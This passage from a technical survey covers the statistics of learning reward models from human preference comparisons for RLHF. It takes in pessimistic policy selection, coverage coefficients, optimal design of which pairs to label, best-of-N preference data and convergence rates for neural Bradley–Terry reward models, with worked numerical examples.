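| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pessimistic rule picks response 4. The margin for response 4 shrinks as n grows. The margins for responses 1 and 2 stay at 4.9 because the share of comparisons that involve the first weight falls as fast as the precision rises. The rule can still be too cautious. With 1,001 comparisons instead of 10,001, the margin for response 4 is 0.15, so the rule picks response 3 and loses 0.1.

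The guarantee for this method depends on a coverage coefficient,

Q = √((u* − v)ᵀS⁻¹(u* − v)),

where u* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ C Q √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

The proof supposes that the true weights lie within the confidence region, so no policy's lower bound exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's true value is then at least its lower bound, which is at least the best policy's lower bound, because the method chooses the policy with the highest lower bound. The best policy's lower bound is below its true value by at most twice its margin. Only the best policy's margin enters the result, so it does not matter how poorly the data cover the others. In the example, Q is √(n/(n − 1)), or almost exactly 1 (the paper omits the square root). The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one,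 so the method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.

Q uses the average feature vector over all prompts, so errors on different prompts can cancel, and the data do not have to cover the best response to each prompt. The reference vector v matters because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose one prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first weight. The coefficient is therefore infinite with v = 0, but at most 1 with v = (1, 0). Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

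They also prove that no method can do much better. For d > 6, Q ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dQ², every method has a regret of at least cQ√(d/n) on some problem with a coverage coefficient of at most Q. The hard problems have d/3 prompts with three responses each. One response is slightly better or slightly worse than a second, and only a fraction 2/Q² of the comparisons involve the first. With 300 features, a coefficient of 10 and a million comparisons, each of the 100 prompts gets 10,000 comparisons, but only 200 of them involve that response, too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.1. The upper and lower bounds depend on n, d and Q in the same way, but only the upper bound includes the factor 1/γ for the range of rewards.

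When the reward is a neural network, the margin has no simple formula. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's training penalty can serve as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy close to the original model and so discourages responses unlike those in the data. The matrix S can also help in choosing which pairs to compare next.

### Rankings of several responses

Labelers often rank more than two responses at a time. Zhu and colleagues extend the theory to rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge builds the ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those left with probability proportional to e^r. They study estimating the reward either by maximizing the likelihood of the complete rankings or, as InstructGPT did, by splitting each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating them as ordinary comparisons.

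Both estimates have an error of order √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings, not pairs. The bound for complete rankings has an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root. Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose proof, because the estimate from complete rankings is more precise in large samples.

For responses with equal rewards, the difference can be worked out exactly. A ranking of nine responses contains as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons when fitted as a whole, and 10.8 when split into its 36 pairs. Splitting therefore loses about an eighth of the information. Counting the pairs as 36 independent comparisons is a more serious mistake, because it makes the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.8.

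### Classes of reward functions beyond the linear

Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for rewards that depend smoothly but nonlinearly on their weights. The bound includes a term proportional to the curvature of the reward, and this term does not shrink as n grows. A bound that goes to zero for nonlinear rewards needs a different proof, based on the size of the whole class of possible reward functions.

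The simplest case is a finite list of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of maximum likelihood for such a list when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

1. Take one wrong candidate, and let D be the sum, over all comparisons, of the squared difference between its preference probability and the true one. The probability that this candidate fits the data at least as well as the truth is at most e^(−D/2).
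2. Add up this probability over all N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits as well as the truth has D ≤ 2 ln(N/δ). This includes the maximum-likelihood estimate.
3. Convert probabilities into rewards. Reward gaps lie between −1 and 1, where the slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/(2e), or 0.18. An error in the reward gap is therefore at most 2e times the error in the probability, and its square is at most 4e² times the squared error.

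Together these steps give

average squared error in the reward gaps ≤ 8e² ln(N/δ)/n,

with 8e² equal to about 59. The paper prints 2e, or about 5.4, because it does not square the slope bound in the third step and also loses the factor 2 in the second. The next lemma in the paper, which covers new pairs from the same distribution, inherits the mistake, and its constant rises from about 16 to more than 120. The rate 1/n is unaffected, but the bound requires about 11 times as many comparisons for the same error on the compared pairs.

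A linear reward with 4,096 weights stored in 16 bits each is one of 2^65,536 candidates, so ln N is about 45,400. With the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the printed constant gives an average squared error of at most 1.5. The corrected constant gives a bound of 16, which guarantees nothing, because two gaps between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2 and the squared error therefore never exceeds 4.

For infinite classes, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces N with the bracketing number. An ε-bracket is a pair of functions at most ε apart, and it contains every preference function that lies between them. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain the whole class. For linear rewards under Bradley–Terry, the paper shows that ln N(ε) is at most of order d ln(LB/ε). If ε is 1/n, LB is 5 and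 n is 169,000, ln(LB/ε) is about 14. Applying this general method to linear rewards therefore gives a bound looser than the direct one by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. But the method also works for any other class whose bracketing number is known, including suitable neural networks.

The pessimistic method also works for these classes. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the maximum, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set. Before taking the worst case, they subtract the average reward under a reference distribution, which plays the role of v. They recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two compared responses.

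Coverage can also be defined for a general class of reward functions. For each function in the class, take the ratio of its average error in the reward gap between the policy's responses and the reference responses to its root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative. In the linear case, the ratio is Δ·(u − v)/√(ΔᵀSΔ), and its largest value over all Δ is √((u − v)ᵀS⁻¹(u − v)), the coefficient of Zhu and colleagues. A policy can have good coverage even if its responses never appear in the data, as long as every function in the class that is wrong about them is also wrong about some compared pairs. Adding functions to the class cannot lower the coefficient, and can raise it if they fit the data but are wrong elsewhere.

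Zhan and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough to compete with any policy that has a bounded coefficient. They also prove lower bounds showing that such a condition is necessary, and that learning from preferences can require more coverage than learning from directly observed rewards. Finding the best policy under the worst-case reward is computationally hard in general, so for practical use they turn the likelihood constraint into a penalty.

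Wu and colleagues show that the plain maximum-likelihood estimate can be enough when the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(ηr) and then normalizes, where r is the response's reward and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of e^η, so one chance win cannot move nearly all the probability to a bad response. The penalized objective is also flat near its maximum, so the loss is proportional to the squared error in the rewards and falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

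This is consistent with the example with four responses. Wu and colleagues measure the loss in the penalized objective, not in reward alone, and they require the data to include every response that the reference policy might produce, whereas response 4 in the example appears in no comparison. Their bound also contains the factor e^(2η), which is about 7 for η = 1 and 485 million for η = 10. The dependence on coverage that pessimism was designed to handle therefore returns when the penalty is weak.

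### When annotators disagree

All these bounds assume that annotators share one reward function. If they don't, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges, but possibly not to the average of their rewards. Suppose half of the annotators have a reward gap of 3 between two responses and the other half have a gap of −1, so the average gap is 1. The first group prefers the first response 95% of the time and the second group 27% of the time. The pooled rate is therefore 61%, and the fitted gap converges to 0.45.

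A confidence interval for such a pooled gap has to allow for the fact that the model is wrong. *Chatbot Arena* uses a standard result for this, which says that maximum-likelihood estimates are still approximately normal in large samples if their covariance is computed with the "sandwich" formula. For a linear reward, let H be the average of p(1 − p)z_i z_iᵀ, and let J be the average of (y_i − p_i)² z_i z_iᵀ, where y_i is 1 or 0 depending on who won and p_i is the fitted probability. The interval for the gap of a pair with feature difference z is

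θ̂·z ± 1.96 √(zᵀH⁻¹JH⁻¹z/n).

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, J and H are approximately equal, and the formula reduces to the usual one.

This version treats the judgments as independent. That is reasonable for the leaderboard, where 90,051 users contributed fewer than three conversations each on average. HH-RLHF has only 143 annotators, who made almost 1,200 comparisons each on average, and judgments by the same person reflect that person's tastes. Suppose that all 169,000 comparisons had the same feature difference, and that the annotators came from the population with gaps of 3 and −1. Treating the judgments as independent would give a standard error of 0.005. Sampling 143 people from that population gives a standard error of about 0.12, 24 times as large, and more judgments from the same people would not reduce it. The usual correction is to sum the terms (y_i − p_i)z_i for each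 annotator and square those sums in J.

Even a correct interval of this kind covers only the pooled gap of 0.45. An interval for the reward of one annotator or group requires a model with separate weights for each. Fang and colleagues left models with differing judges out of their September 2026 survey because many of the statistical foundations are still largely open. They also describe mixtures of several Bradley–Terry models as notoriously difficult to analyze. If each person gives only one judgment, a population in which everyone has a gap of 0.45 would also produce the 61% in the example. Telling the two populations apart requires several judgments from each annotator or further assumptions about how tastes vary.

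## Choosing which pairs to compare (2023 to 2026)

In the example with four responses, regret stayed high because only one comparison involved the first weight. Developers can prevent this by choosing which pairs to label. A language model can easily write several responses to each prompt, so developers have far more candidate pairs than they can afford to label. They usually pick two responses per prompt at random, but the statistical theory of optimal design provides a more careful way to choose.

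### Optimal design for comparisons

Let π(z) be the share of the n comparisons spent on a pair with feature difference z. The average information per comparison about the weights θ is the matrix

M = Σ π(z) p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

and the estimated reward gap of a pair z has a variance of about zᵀM⁻¹z/n. A G-optimal design makes the largest of these variances, over all candidate pairs, as small as possible, so it strengthens M in the direction where the estimates are worst. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for θ.

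In a linear model the factor p(1 − p) disappears and M becomes S, the covariance matrix of the feature differences. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria then select the same designs, and that the largest value of zᵀS⁻¹z under such a design is d, the number of features. The average of zᵀS⁻¹z over the chosen pairs is d for any design, so the largest value cannot be lower. If some candidate had a value above d, shifting a few comparisons to it would increase the determinant of S, so no candidate can be above d when the determinant is at its maximum.

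In the earlier example, the reward depends on the number of correct facts and the length in pages. If three candidate pairs have feature differences of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), an equal split of comparisons gives zᵀS⁻¹z values of 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The optimal design assigns half the comparisons to (0, 1), half to (2, 1) and none to (1, 0), which gives values of 1, 2 and 2. The equal split therefore needs 25% more comparisons for the same worst-case precision.

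The optimal design is different under the logistic model. Suppose each fact is worth 2 and length is worth nothing. The pair (2, 1) then has a reward gap of 4, so comparing it gives information of only 0.018, versus 0.105 for (1, 0) and 0.25 for (0, 1). The D-optimal design drops (2, 1) and splits the comparisons between the other two. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the weight for facts is 0.14, compared with 0.17 under the linear design. The D-optimal and G-optimal criteria also no longer agree, unless the G-optimal criterion multiplies each variance by p(1 − p).

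Because p depends on the unknown θ, the factor p(1 − p) can't be calculated before collecting labels. One option is to ignore it. If reward gaps never exceed 2, the factor stays between 0.105 and 0.25, so ignoring it requires at most 2.4 times as many comparisons for the same determinant. For gaps of up to 6, it requires at most about 100 times as many.

### Designs fixed before labeling

A G-optimal design creates the coverage that the earlier theorems assumed. The data-weighted error is of order √(d/n), and zᵀS⁻¹z is at most d for every candidate, so the error in any candidate's reward gap is at most of order √(d/n) · √d = d/√n. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this order, up to logarithms, on the regret at the worst prompt. It also proves that no method can achieve a better order in the worst case.

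The upper and lower bounds have very different constants. For 100 features and a million comparisons, the upper bound on expected regret is about 10 and the lower bound is about 0.0002. Rewards in this setting lie between −1 and 1, so regret never exceeds 2, and with 100 features the upper bound only drops below that after about 33 million comparisons. The theorem assumes known features, a linear reward, labels that follow Bradley–Terry, and access to all prompts in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that if an adversary reveals the prompts one at a time, regret can stay above a positive constant under any method, even with two features.

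*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the equivalence of the two criteria to prompts for which a labeler ranks K responses. Its method, Dope, computes how often to ask about each prompt. With Dope, the squared error in a prompt's reward gaps, summed over its pairs of responses, is at most of order K⁶d²/n. Most of the dependence on K comes from the bound for complete rankings that Zhu and colleagues considered loose. Sampling prompts uniformly can be much worse. For example, if only one of 2,000 prompts involves a certain feature, only about one label in 2,000 will be for that prompt.

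In a simulation with 36 features, Dope needed 60 rankings to match the best result other methods reached with 100. With questions from two real datasets, it needed 150 rankings instead of 500 for one and 300 instead of 1,000 for the other. However, Mukherjee and colleagues simulated all the labels from a linear reward, so the assumptions held exactly.

### Choosing pairs as labels arrive

The other option is to estimate p from the labels collected so far. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, 2024) update the estimate after each label, then compare the pair with the largest zᵀM⁻¹z. Their method, APO, has worst-prompt regret of order d√(κ/n), ignoring logarithms and the length of θ, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest possible p(1 − p). Like the previous two theorems, this result assumes a linear reward in known features and a single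 Bradley–Terry annotator.

To show that choosing prompts at random can fail, Das and colleagues construct N prompts with two responses each. The difference between the two responses' features is the same for all but one of the prompts, and the better response's reward is higher by ln(N − 1) on every prompt. With N = 10,000 and 100 random comparisons, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the unusual prompt and the better response wins every comparison. The estimate then picks the wrong response on the unusual prompt and loses 9.2 in reward. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is only 0.0009, so the example matters mainly to someone who needs the right response on every prompt. APO would select the unusual prompt by its second comparison, but its theorem does not show this advantage, because √κ is about N here and the bound is useless until n is far above N².

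In an experiment on film reviews, APO was more accurate with 5% of 5,000 preference pairs, labelled by a sentiment classifier, than random selection was with 40%. On HH-RLHF, policies trained with APO's reward model won 60% to 40% against those trained with random selection, as scored by another reward model.

Liu, Shi and Sun choose the annotator as well as the pair (*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024). They give each annotator a rationality β for each topic, and model the probability of preferring A to B as p = sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B))). A label then contributes information β²p(1 − p)z zᵀ, where z is the difference between the feature vectors of A and B. The most rational annotator is not always the most informative, because their verdict may be nearly certain in advance. For a reward gap of 1, β²p(1 − p) is 0.20 at β = 1, peaks at 0.44 near β = 2.4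 and falls to 0.28 at β = 4.

Liu and colleagues' method picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the estimated information matrix. They prove that the errors in the resulting estimate are approximately normal in large samples, with the same covariance as under the D-optimal design. The proof assumes that the values of β are known and that the reward is linear in fixed features. A pessimistic policy based on the estimate has regret of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

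The next table shows results from a simulation (five features, 1,000 labels) and from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings (3,072 features, 5,000 labels). For PRISM, it gives the average human score of the responses selected using the learned reward from sets of two to four.

| What the method chooses | Error in the weights, simulation | Human score, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 |
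| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, ignoring p(1 − p) | 1.84 | 68.8 |
| Pairs only, with APO | 1.99 | 66.2 |
| Nothing (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 |

In the simulation, every method of choosing pairs beat random selection, but all the errors were larger than 1.12, the length of the true weight vector. Estimating zero for every weight would therefore have been more accurate. On the human ratings, choosing only the pairs gave no clear gain over random selection, and APO did worse. The evidence that optimal design helps is therefore much stronger for data that follow the model than for human judgments.

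### Close pairs and clear pairs

Uncertainty sampling, a common approach according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), selects the pairs where the reward model is least confident. These pairs have the largest p(1 − p), but the rule doesn't account for z. It can therefore select two nearly identical responses, which have p close to 1/2 under any weights, even though comparing them gives almost no information about θ. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) instead adapts classical design methods, which account for both p(1 − p) and z, to Bradley–Terry reward models.

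When the reward depends on a single feature, the information a comparison gives about that feature's weight is proportional to g²p(1 − p), where g is the reward gap and p is the probability that the better response wins. This peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Comparisons of clearly different responses can therefore be the most useful for learning the weight, even though comparisons of equally good responses give the most information about the gap itself.

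The best choice of pairs also depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want to put every candidate pair in the right order. They object that G- and D-optimal designs keep refining estimates of gaps whose sign is already certain. Their design minimizes the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z/(θ·z)², which directs labels to near ties. In one example, each of d pairs tests its own weight, and every weight is 1 except the last, which is ε. A rule that always picks the most uncertain gap needs about d/ε² labels, while a rule that stops labeling a pair once its sign is clear needs about d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200 when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Anyone who cares only about regret could get most of this saving, since putting the last pair in the wrong order loses only 0.1.

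Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in their label count is optimal up to a factor that depends on the range of reward gaps. The method with this guarantee must label every selected pair a second time, because its confidence bound holds only if the choice of pairs does not depend on their outcomes.

People also label near ties least consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They were so inconsistent on pairs they had rated "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often.

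Under Bradley–Terry, the information in a comparison, p(1 − p), already accounts for such inconsistency, so it is no reason to avoid close pairs. If repeated judgments are independent, 68% agreement corresponds to average information of 0.16 per comparison. Random slips are not a reason either, because they remove a larger share of the information from lopsided pairs. If 10% of labels are coin flips, the information from an even match falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but for a pair that attentive judges decide the same way 99% of the time, it falls from 0.010 to 0.001. Systematic bias is a better reason to avoid close pairs. If labelers favor longer responses as though length were worth 0.3 in reward, the bias changes the majority's choice only when the true gap is below 0.3, and methods that look for near ties would collect many such pairs.

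### Best-of-N preference data

Developers also often build clear pairs by drawing N responses to a prompt from a language model, selecting the best, and pairing it with a random other response or with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward such data identify. It builds on a result from *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, which shows that if the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws for each prompt, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of being drawn as the preferred response and its probability of being drawn as the rejected one.

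Suppose the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model, and let F(A) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than A. When every single response is rare, the fitted reward gap is approximately

(N − 1) ln(F(A)/F(B)).

With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile scores 1.8 above one at the 50th. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch, the gap between the same two responses is 6.6. Both versions preserve the true order, but the size of the gap depends on N and on the language model that wrote the responses. Doubling every true reward would leave the data unchanged, so these rewards cannot be used to measure how much true reward a wrong choice would lose.

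In practice, the rejected response comes from the same batch, so the better response always wins and no finite rewards maximize the likelihood. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards are bounded, the fitted reward gaps still approach those of the independent versions as N grows. They assume that whoever selects the best response never makes a mistake.

A larger N widens the fitted gaps, which makes the order easier to recover from noisy estimates. But according to Pukdee and colleagues, it also lowers connectivity, a measure of how reliably reward functions that agree on the compared pairs also agree on the test pairs. Their lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with N, which is too pessimistic when the rejected response is a fresh draw and the test pairs are random. In that case, the average squared disagreement between any two reward functions on the compared pairs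 is at least half of that on random pairs, whatever N is. When the rejected response is the worst of N, connectivity can become very small, because nearly all comparisons involve the two extremes.

Large N has another drawback, even with fresh draws. Only 0.4% of best-of-8 winners come from the bottom half of the responses, compared with 25% for N = 2. With N = 8, poor responses almost always lose, so the data contain little information about how they rank against each other. This may explain why, in one simulation with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8, although larger N had been better in small samples.

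Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In an experiment where an existing reward model judged a language model's responses, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many responses. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, not the log₂ N that the paper gives, which is the number of rounds. That makes 30,720 comparisons for all 2,048 pairs, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. Using N = 16 therefore saves labeling only if a person can pick the best of 16 with much less effort than 15 separate comparisons.

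They also advise developers to adjust the mix of responses that the language model generates. The fitted gap between two responses widens when more of the model's output falls between them in quality, so changing the mix can make important distinctions easier to learn. For safety, this means including many mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. In an experiment on a safety dataset with N = 4, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it.

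## First convergence rate for neural reward models (2024 to 2025)

The guarantees for linear rewards assume features in which the true reward is linear. Developers seldom know such features, so they train a neural network to learn how the reward depends on the text. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), first posted in November 2024, proves the first convergence rate for a neural Bradley–Terry reward model.

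In this setting, a language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of d numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The embedding stays fixed during training. The true reward r is an unknown function of the embedding. A ReLU network, which alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, x), estimates r. The same network scores both responses in a pair, and training minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is therefore non-parametric, but the link function is still the sigmoid.

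### Truncated KL risk

Suppose the first response of a pair wins with probability p and the network predicts p̂. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

p ln(p/p̂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p̂)).

The KL risk is the KL divergence averaged over new pairs and possible datasets. It equals the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The divergence is infinite if the model assigns probability 0 to an outcome that sometimes happens.

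Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, show that this can make the average risk of maximum likelihood infinite even in a trivial problem. Every true probability is 1/2, and the candidate functions include one that predicts 0 on one part of the input space and 1 on another. All n observations can fall in these two parts with labels that match the predictions. With a single input and parts that each cover a third of its range, this happens once in 59,049 samples of size 10. The function then fits the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it, and its infinite risk makes the average over all samples infinite.

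The sigmoid of a finite score is never exactly 0, so the risk of a Bradley–Terry network is finite, but it can be enormous. The remedy is to cap each logarithm at a level B:

p · min(B, ln(p/p̂)) + (1 − p) · min(B, ln((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))).

The average of this quantity is the truncated KL risk, which is never negative if B is at least 2. Because of the cap, the truncated divergence barely changes as a bad prediction becomes more extreme. When both items are equally likely to be preferred and B = 2, predicted probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 give truncated divergences of 0.66 and 0.65, although they correspond to reward gaps of −4.6 and −13.8.

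### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns n independent comparisons. Write

φ = c · n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)),

where c lies between 2 and 16 and depends only on α, β and d. The appendix of the paper lists these conditions:

- The true reward has smoothness β. For β = 2, for example, its slopes cannot change faster than a fixed rate. In general, the sizes of the reward, its derivatives and the rate at which the highest derivative changes must add up to at most a constant Q.
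- The preference probabilities have a small-value index α between 0 and 1. For a random pair from the data distribution, the chance that a given response's probability of winning is t or less must be at most Ct^α, for every t up to 1.
- The network's weights lie between −1 and 1, and the number of nonzero weights is of order nφ ln n. It has L hidden layers, where L is at least a multiple of ln n and at most of order nφ. Each hidden layer has at least of order nφ units.
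- Training ends near the global minimum. On average, the training loss exceeds the lowest loss of any network in the class by no more than a constant times BφL(ln n)².

For large enough n, it follows that

truncated KL risk ≤ C′BφL(ln n)².

The small-value index is almost the opposite of the margin exponent, which other papers also call α. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber point out that probabilities near 0 or 1 make the winner easier to predict but the probabilities harder to estimate.

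The d in the rate is the dimension of one embedding, although a preference probability depends on two embeddings and so on 2d numbers. Sun and colleagues could have joined the two embeddings and applied the theorem of Bos and Schmidt-Hieber directly, but the rate would then contain 2d, and the fitted network would not give a score for a single response. With β = 2, d = 5 and α = 1, halving the bound takes about 4.8 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithms, but would take 11.3 times as many if the rate contained 2d.

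For embeddings with thousands of dimensions, the exponent is close to zero, so the bound hardly shrinks as data accumulate. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, shows that networks can avoid this problem in ordinary regression if the unknown function is a composition of simpler functions, each with few inputs. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber expect the same for probabilities, but the theorem for reward models does not assume this structure.

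### How the proof works

The proof balances the error of the best available network against the error from choosing a network with noisy data.

1. A result of Schmidt-Hieber provides a network that stays within a constant times 1/M of the true reward everywhere. Ignoring logarithms, it needs of order M^(d/β) nonzero weights.
2. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber show that such a network has a KL risk of order 1/M^(1+α), again up to logarithms.
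3. Apart from the shortfall in training, the fitted network has a training loss no higher than that of the network in step 1. Its risk can therefore be larger only because of noise. A finite list of networks approximates the whole class, and a standard inequality bounds the noise for every network on the list at once. The inequality needs a limit on each term, which the cap B supplies. This adds an error of order BM^(d/β)L(ln n)²/n.
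4. A larger M reduces the error in step 2 and increases the one in step 3. The two balance when M is of order n^(β/((1+α)β+d)), which gives the rate φ.

Sun and colleagues adapt steps 1 and 3 to a network that scores each response separately, and this is where d replaces 2d.

The small-value condition is unnecessary here. The smoothness condition keeps every reward between −Q and Q, so every preference probability is at least 1/(1 + e^(2Q)). The small-value condition therefore always holds with α = 1, although C may have to be as large as 22,000 when Q = 5. A more direct argument avoids this constant. If a network's reward gap is wrong by δ, the KL divergence is at most δ²/8, whatever the true gap. A network within a/M of the true reward has gap errors of at most 2a/M, so its risk is at most a²/(2M²), the same order as with α = 1.

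The rate is therefore n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, for every reward the theorem covers. The index does matter in the setting of Bos and Schmidt-Hieber, because they assume smooth probabilities, which can reach 0. They also note that this exponent is the best possible for estimating smooth probabilities with d inputs. Sun and colleagues do not prove a lower bound for preference data.

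The networks in the theorem are unlike those people train. For d = 5, β = 2 and 40,000 comparisons, M is about 10, and the formulas for step 1 give a network with 144 hidden layers of about 13,000 units each. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues use two hidden layers, with 1,024 and 512 units and no limit on the number of nonzero weights. The theorem needs that limit because most responses appear in only one comparison, so without it a large enough network could fit every label perfectly by making its rewards more and more extreme.

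Nobody can check the condition on training either, since the global minimum is unknown. *When Distance Distracts* (2026) describes one way training can go wrong. The size of the update from a pair depends on the distance between the network's representations of the two responses as well as on the prediction error. A pair with similar representations therefore has little influence, even if the network ranks the two responses wrongly.

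### From probabilities to reward gaps

Sun and colleagues convert the bound into one on rewards. Up to a constant, the truncated KL risk is at least the average of (√p − √p̂)². For most pairs, the difference between √p and √p̂ is therefore at most of order ε = √(φL) ln n. Multiplying by √p + √p̂ gives a bound on the error in the probability. Dividing by the slope of the sigmoid then gives

error in the reward gap ≤ C″ε(√p + √p̂)/(p̃(1 − p̃)),

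where p̃ is some probability between p and p̂.

The denominator makes the bound weak when one response is far better. If p̂ is close to p, the factor after C″ε is 2√p/(p(1 − p)). Either response can be treated as the first, and the one that usually loses gives the smaller factor. That smaller factor is 5.7 for an even pair, 7.0 when the better response wins 90% of the time, 20 at 99% and 63 at 99.9%. These values assume that ε is small compared with √p. If a response wins 1% of the time, √p is 0.1, so if √p̂ may be off by 0.1, p̂ may be 0 and the error in the reward gap is unbounded. Sun and colleagues conclude that the compared responses should be relatively close in reward.

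Bos and Schmidt-Hieber state that the bound holds on "a large subset of the embedding space". The theorem bounds only the average squared error, so some pairs can have much larger errors. For example, the squared error can exceed ten times its average for up to a tenth of the pairs. They also assume that the inputs spread over the whole cube [0, 1]^d, with a density bounded away from zero. Embeddings of real text probably fill only a small part of the cube, so it is safer to interpret the claim as covering most pairs like those in the data.

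If judges compare only responses to the same prompt, the bound covers only differences in reward between such responses. It also does not cover unusual responses that a language model may produce when optimized for high scores.

### Order consistency and ordinary classifiers

Sun and colleagues propose order consistency as the goal, because picking the best response requires only the right order. Order consistency is the probability that the learned reward orders a pair the same way the annotator does.

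This goal makes sense even when annotators make mistakes. Suppose an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability ξ, which is above 1/2. A model that orders the pair correctly matches the label with probability ξ, compared with 1 − ξ for a model that orders it incorrectly. Misordering a pair therefore lowers expected agreement on that pair by 2ξ − 1. If ξ is at least 0.7 for every pair and a model's agreement is within 2 percentage points of the best possible, the model misorders at most 5% of pairs.

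The proposition in the paper is much weaker. It requires the model to agree with the labels with probability at least 1 − δε, which is 99.75% for δ = ε = 0.05. No model can reach that if annotators mislabel 28% of pairs. If the model meets this requirement and annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the proposition guarantees the right order for 75% of pairs. Adding the two error rates, 0.25% and 2.7%, guarantees it for 97%.

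Since only the order matters for this goal, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. They label every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, then train the classifier on individual responses rather than pairs. Its log-odds serve as the reward. Developers can therefore use methods such as gradient-boosted decision trees without modification.

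The classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, better responses win more often, so the classifier's scores preserve the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, if half of the opponents have a reward of −2 and the other half a reward of 2, responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 get log-odds of 0, 0.45 and 1.83. When each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the mix of opponents differs from prompt to prompt, so the scores show only how a response ranks among others to the same prompt.

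The sizes of the reward gaps matter when developers use the reward to train a language model. If training penalizes moving away from a reference policy, the best policy weights each response's reference probability by e^(ηr). If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and η = 1, a true gap of 1 raises the better response's probability to 73%, but the classifier's gap of 0.45 raises it only to 61%.

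The Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee rewards of a sensible size in practice either. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models trained with this loss are prone to over-optimization, failing to generalize to unseen inputs. They attribute this mainly to excessive spread in the lengths of the network's internal vectors. To restrain abnormally large rewards, they push the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero.

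### Over 12,000 runs with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on prompts from the harmless and helpful parts of HH-RLHF, with about 42,000 training prompts in each. Six language models wrote the responses: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The runs also varied the label noise, the number of labels, how pairs were chosen, the type of reward model and the random seed.

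The preference labels came from an existing "golden" reward model. It labeled each pair correctly with probability sigmoid(b × gap), where the gap is the absolute difference between the model's two scores. A larger b simulates a more careful annotator. The table shows the resulting share of wrong labels.

| b | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% |
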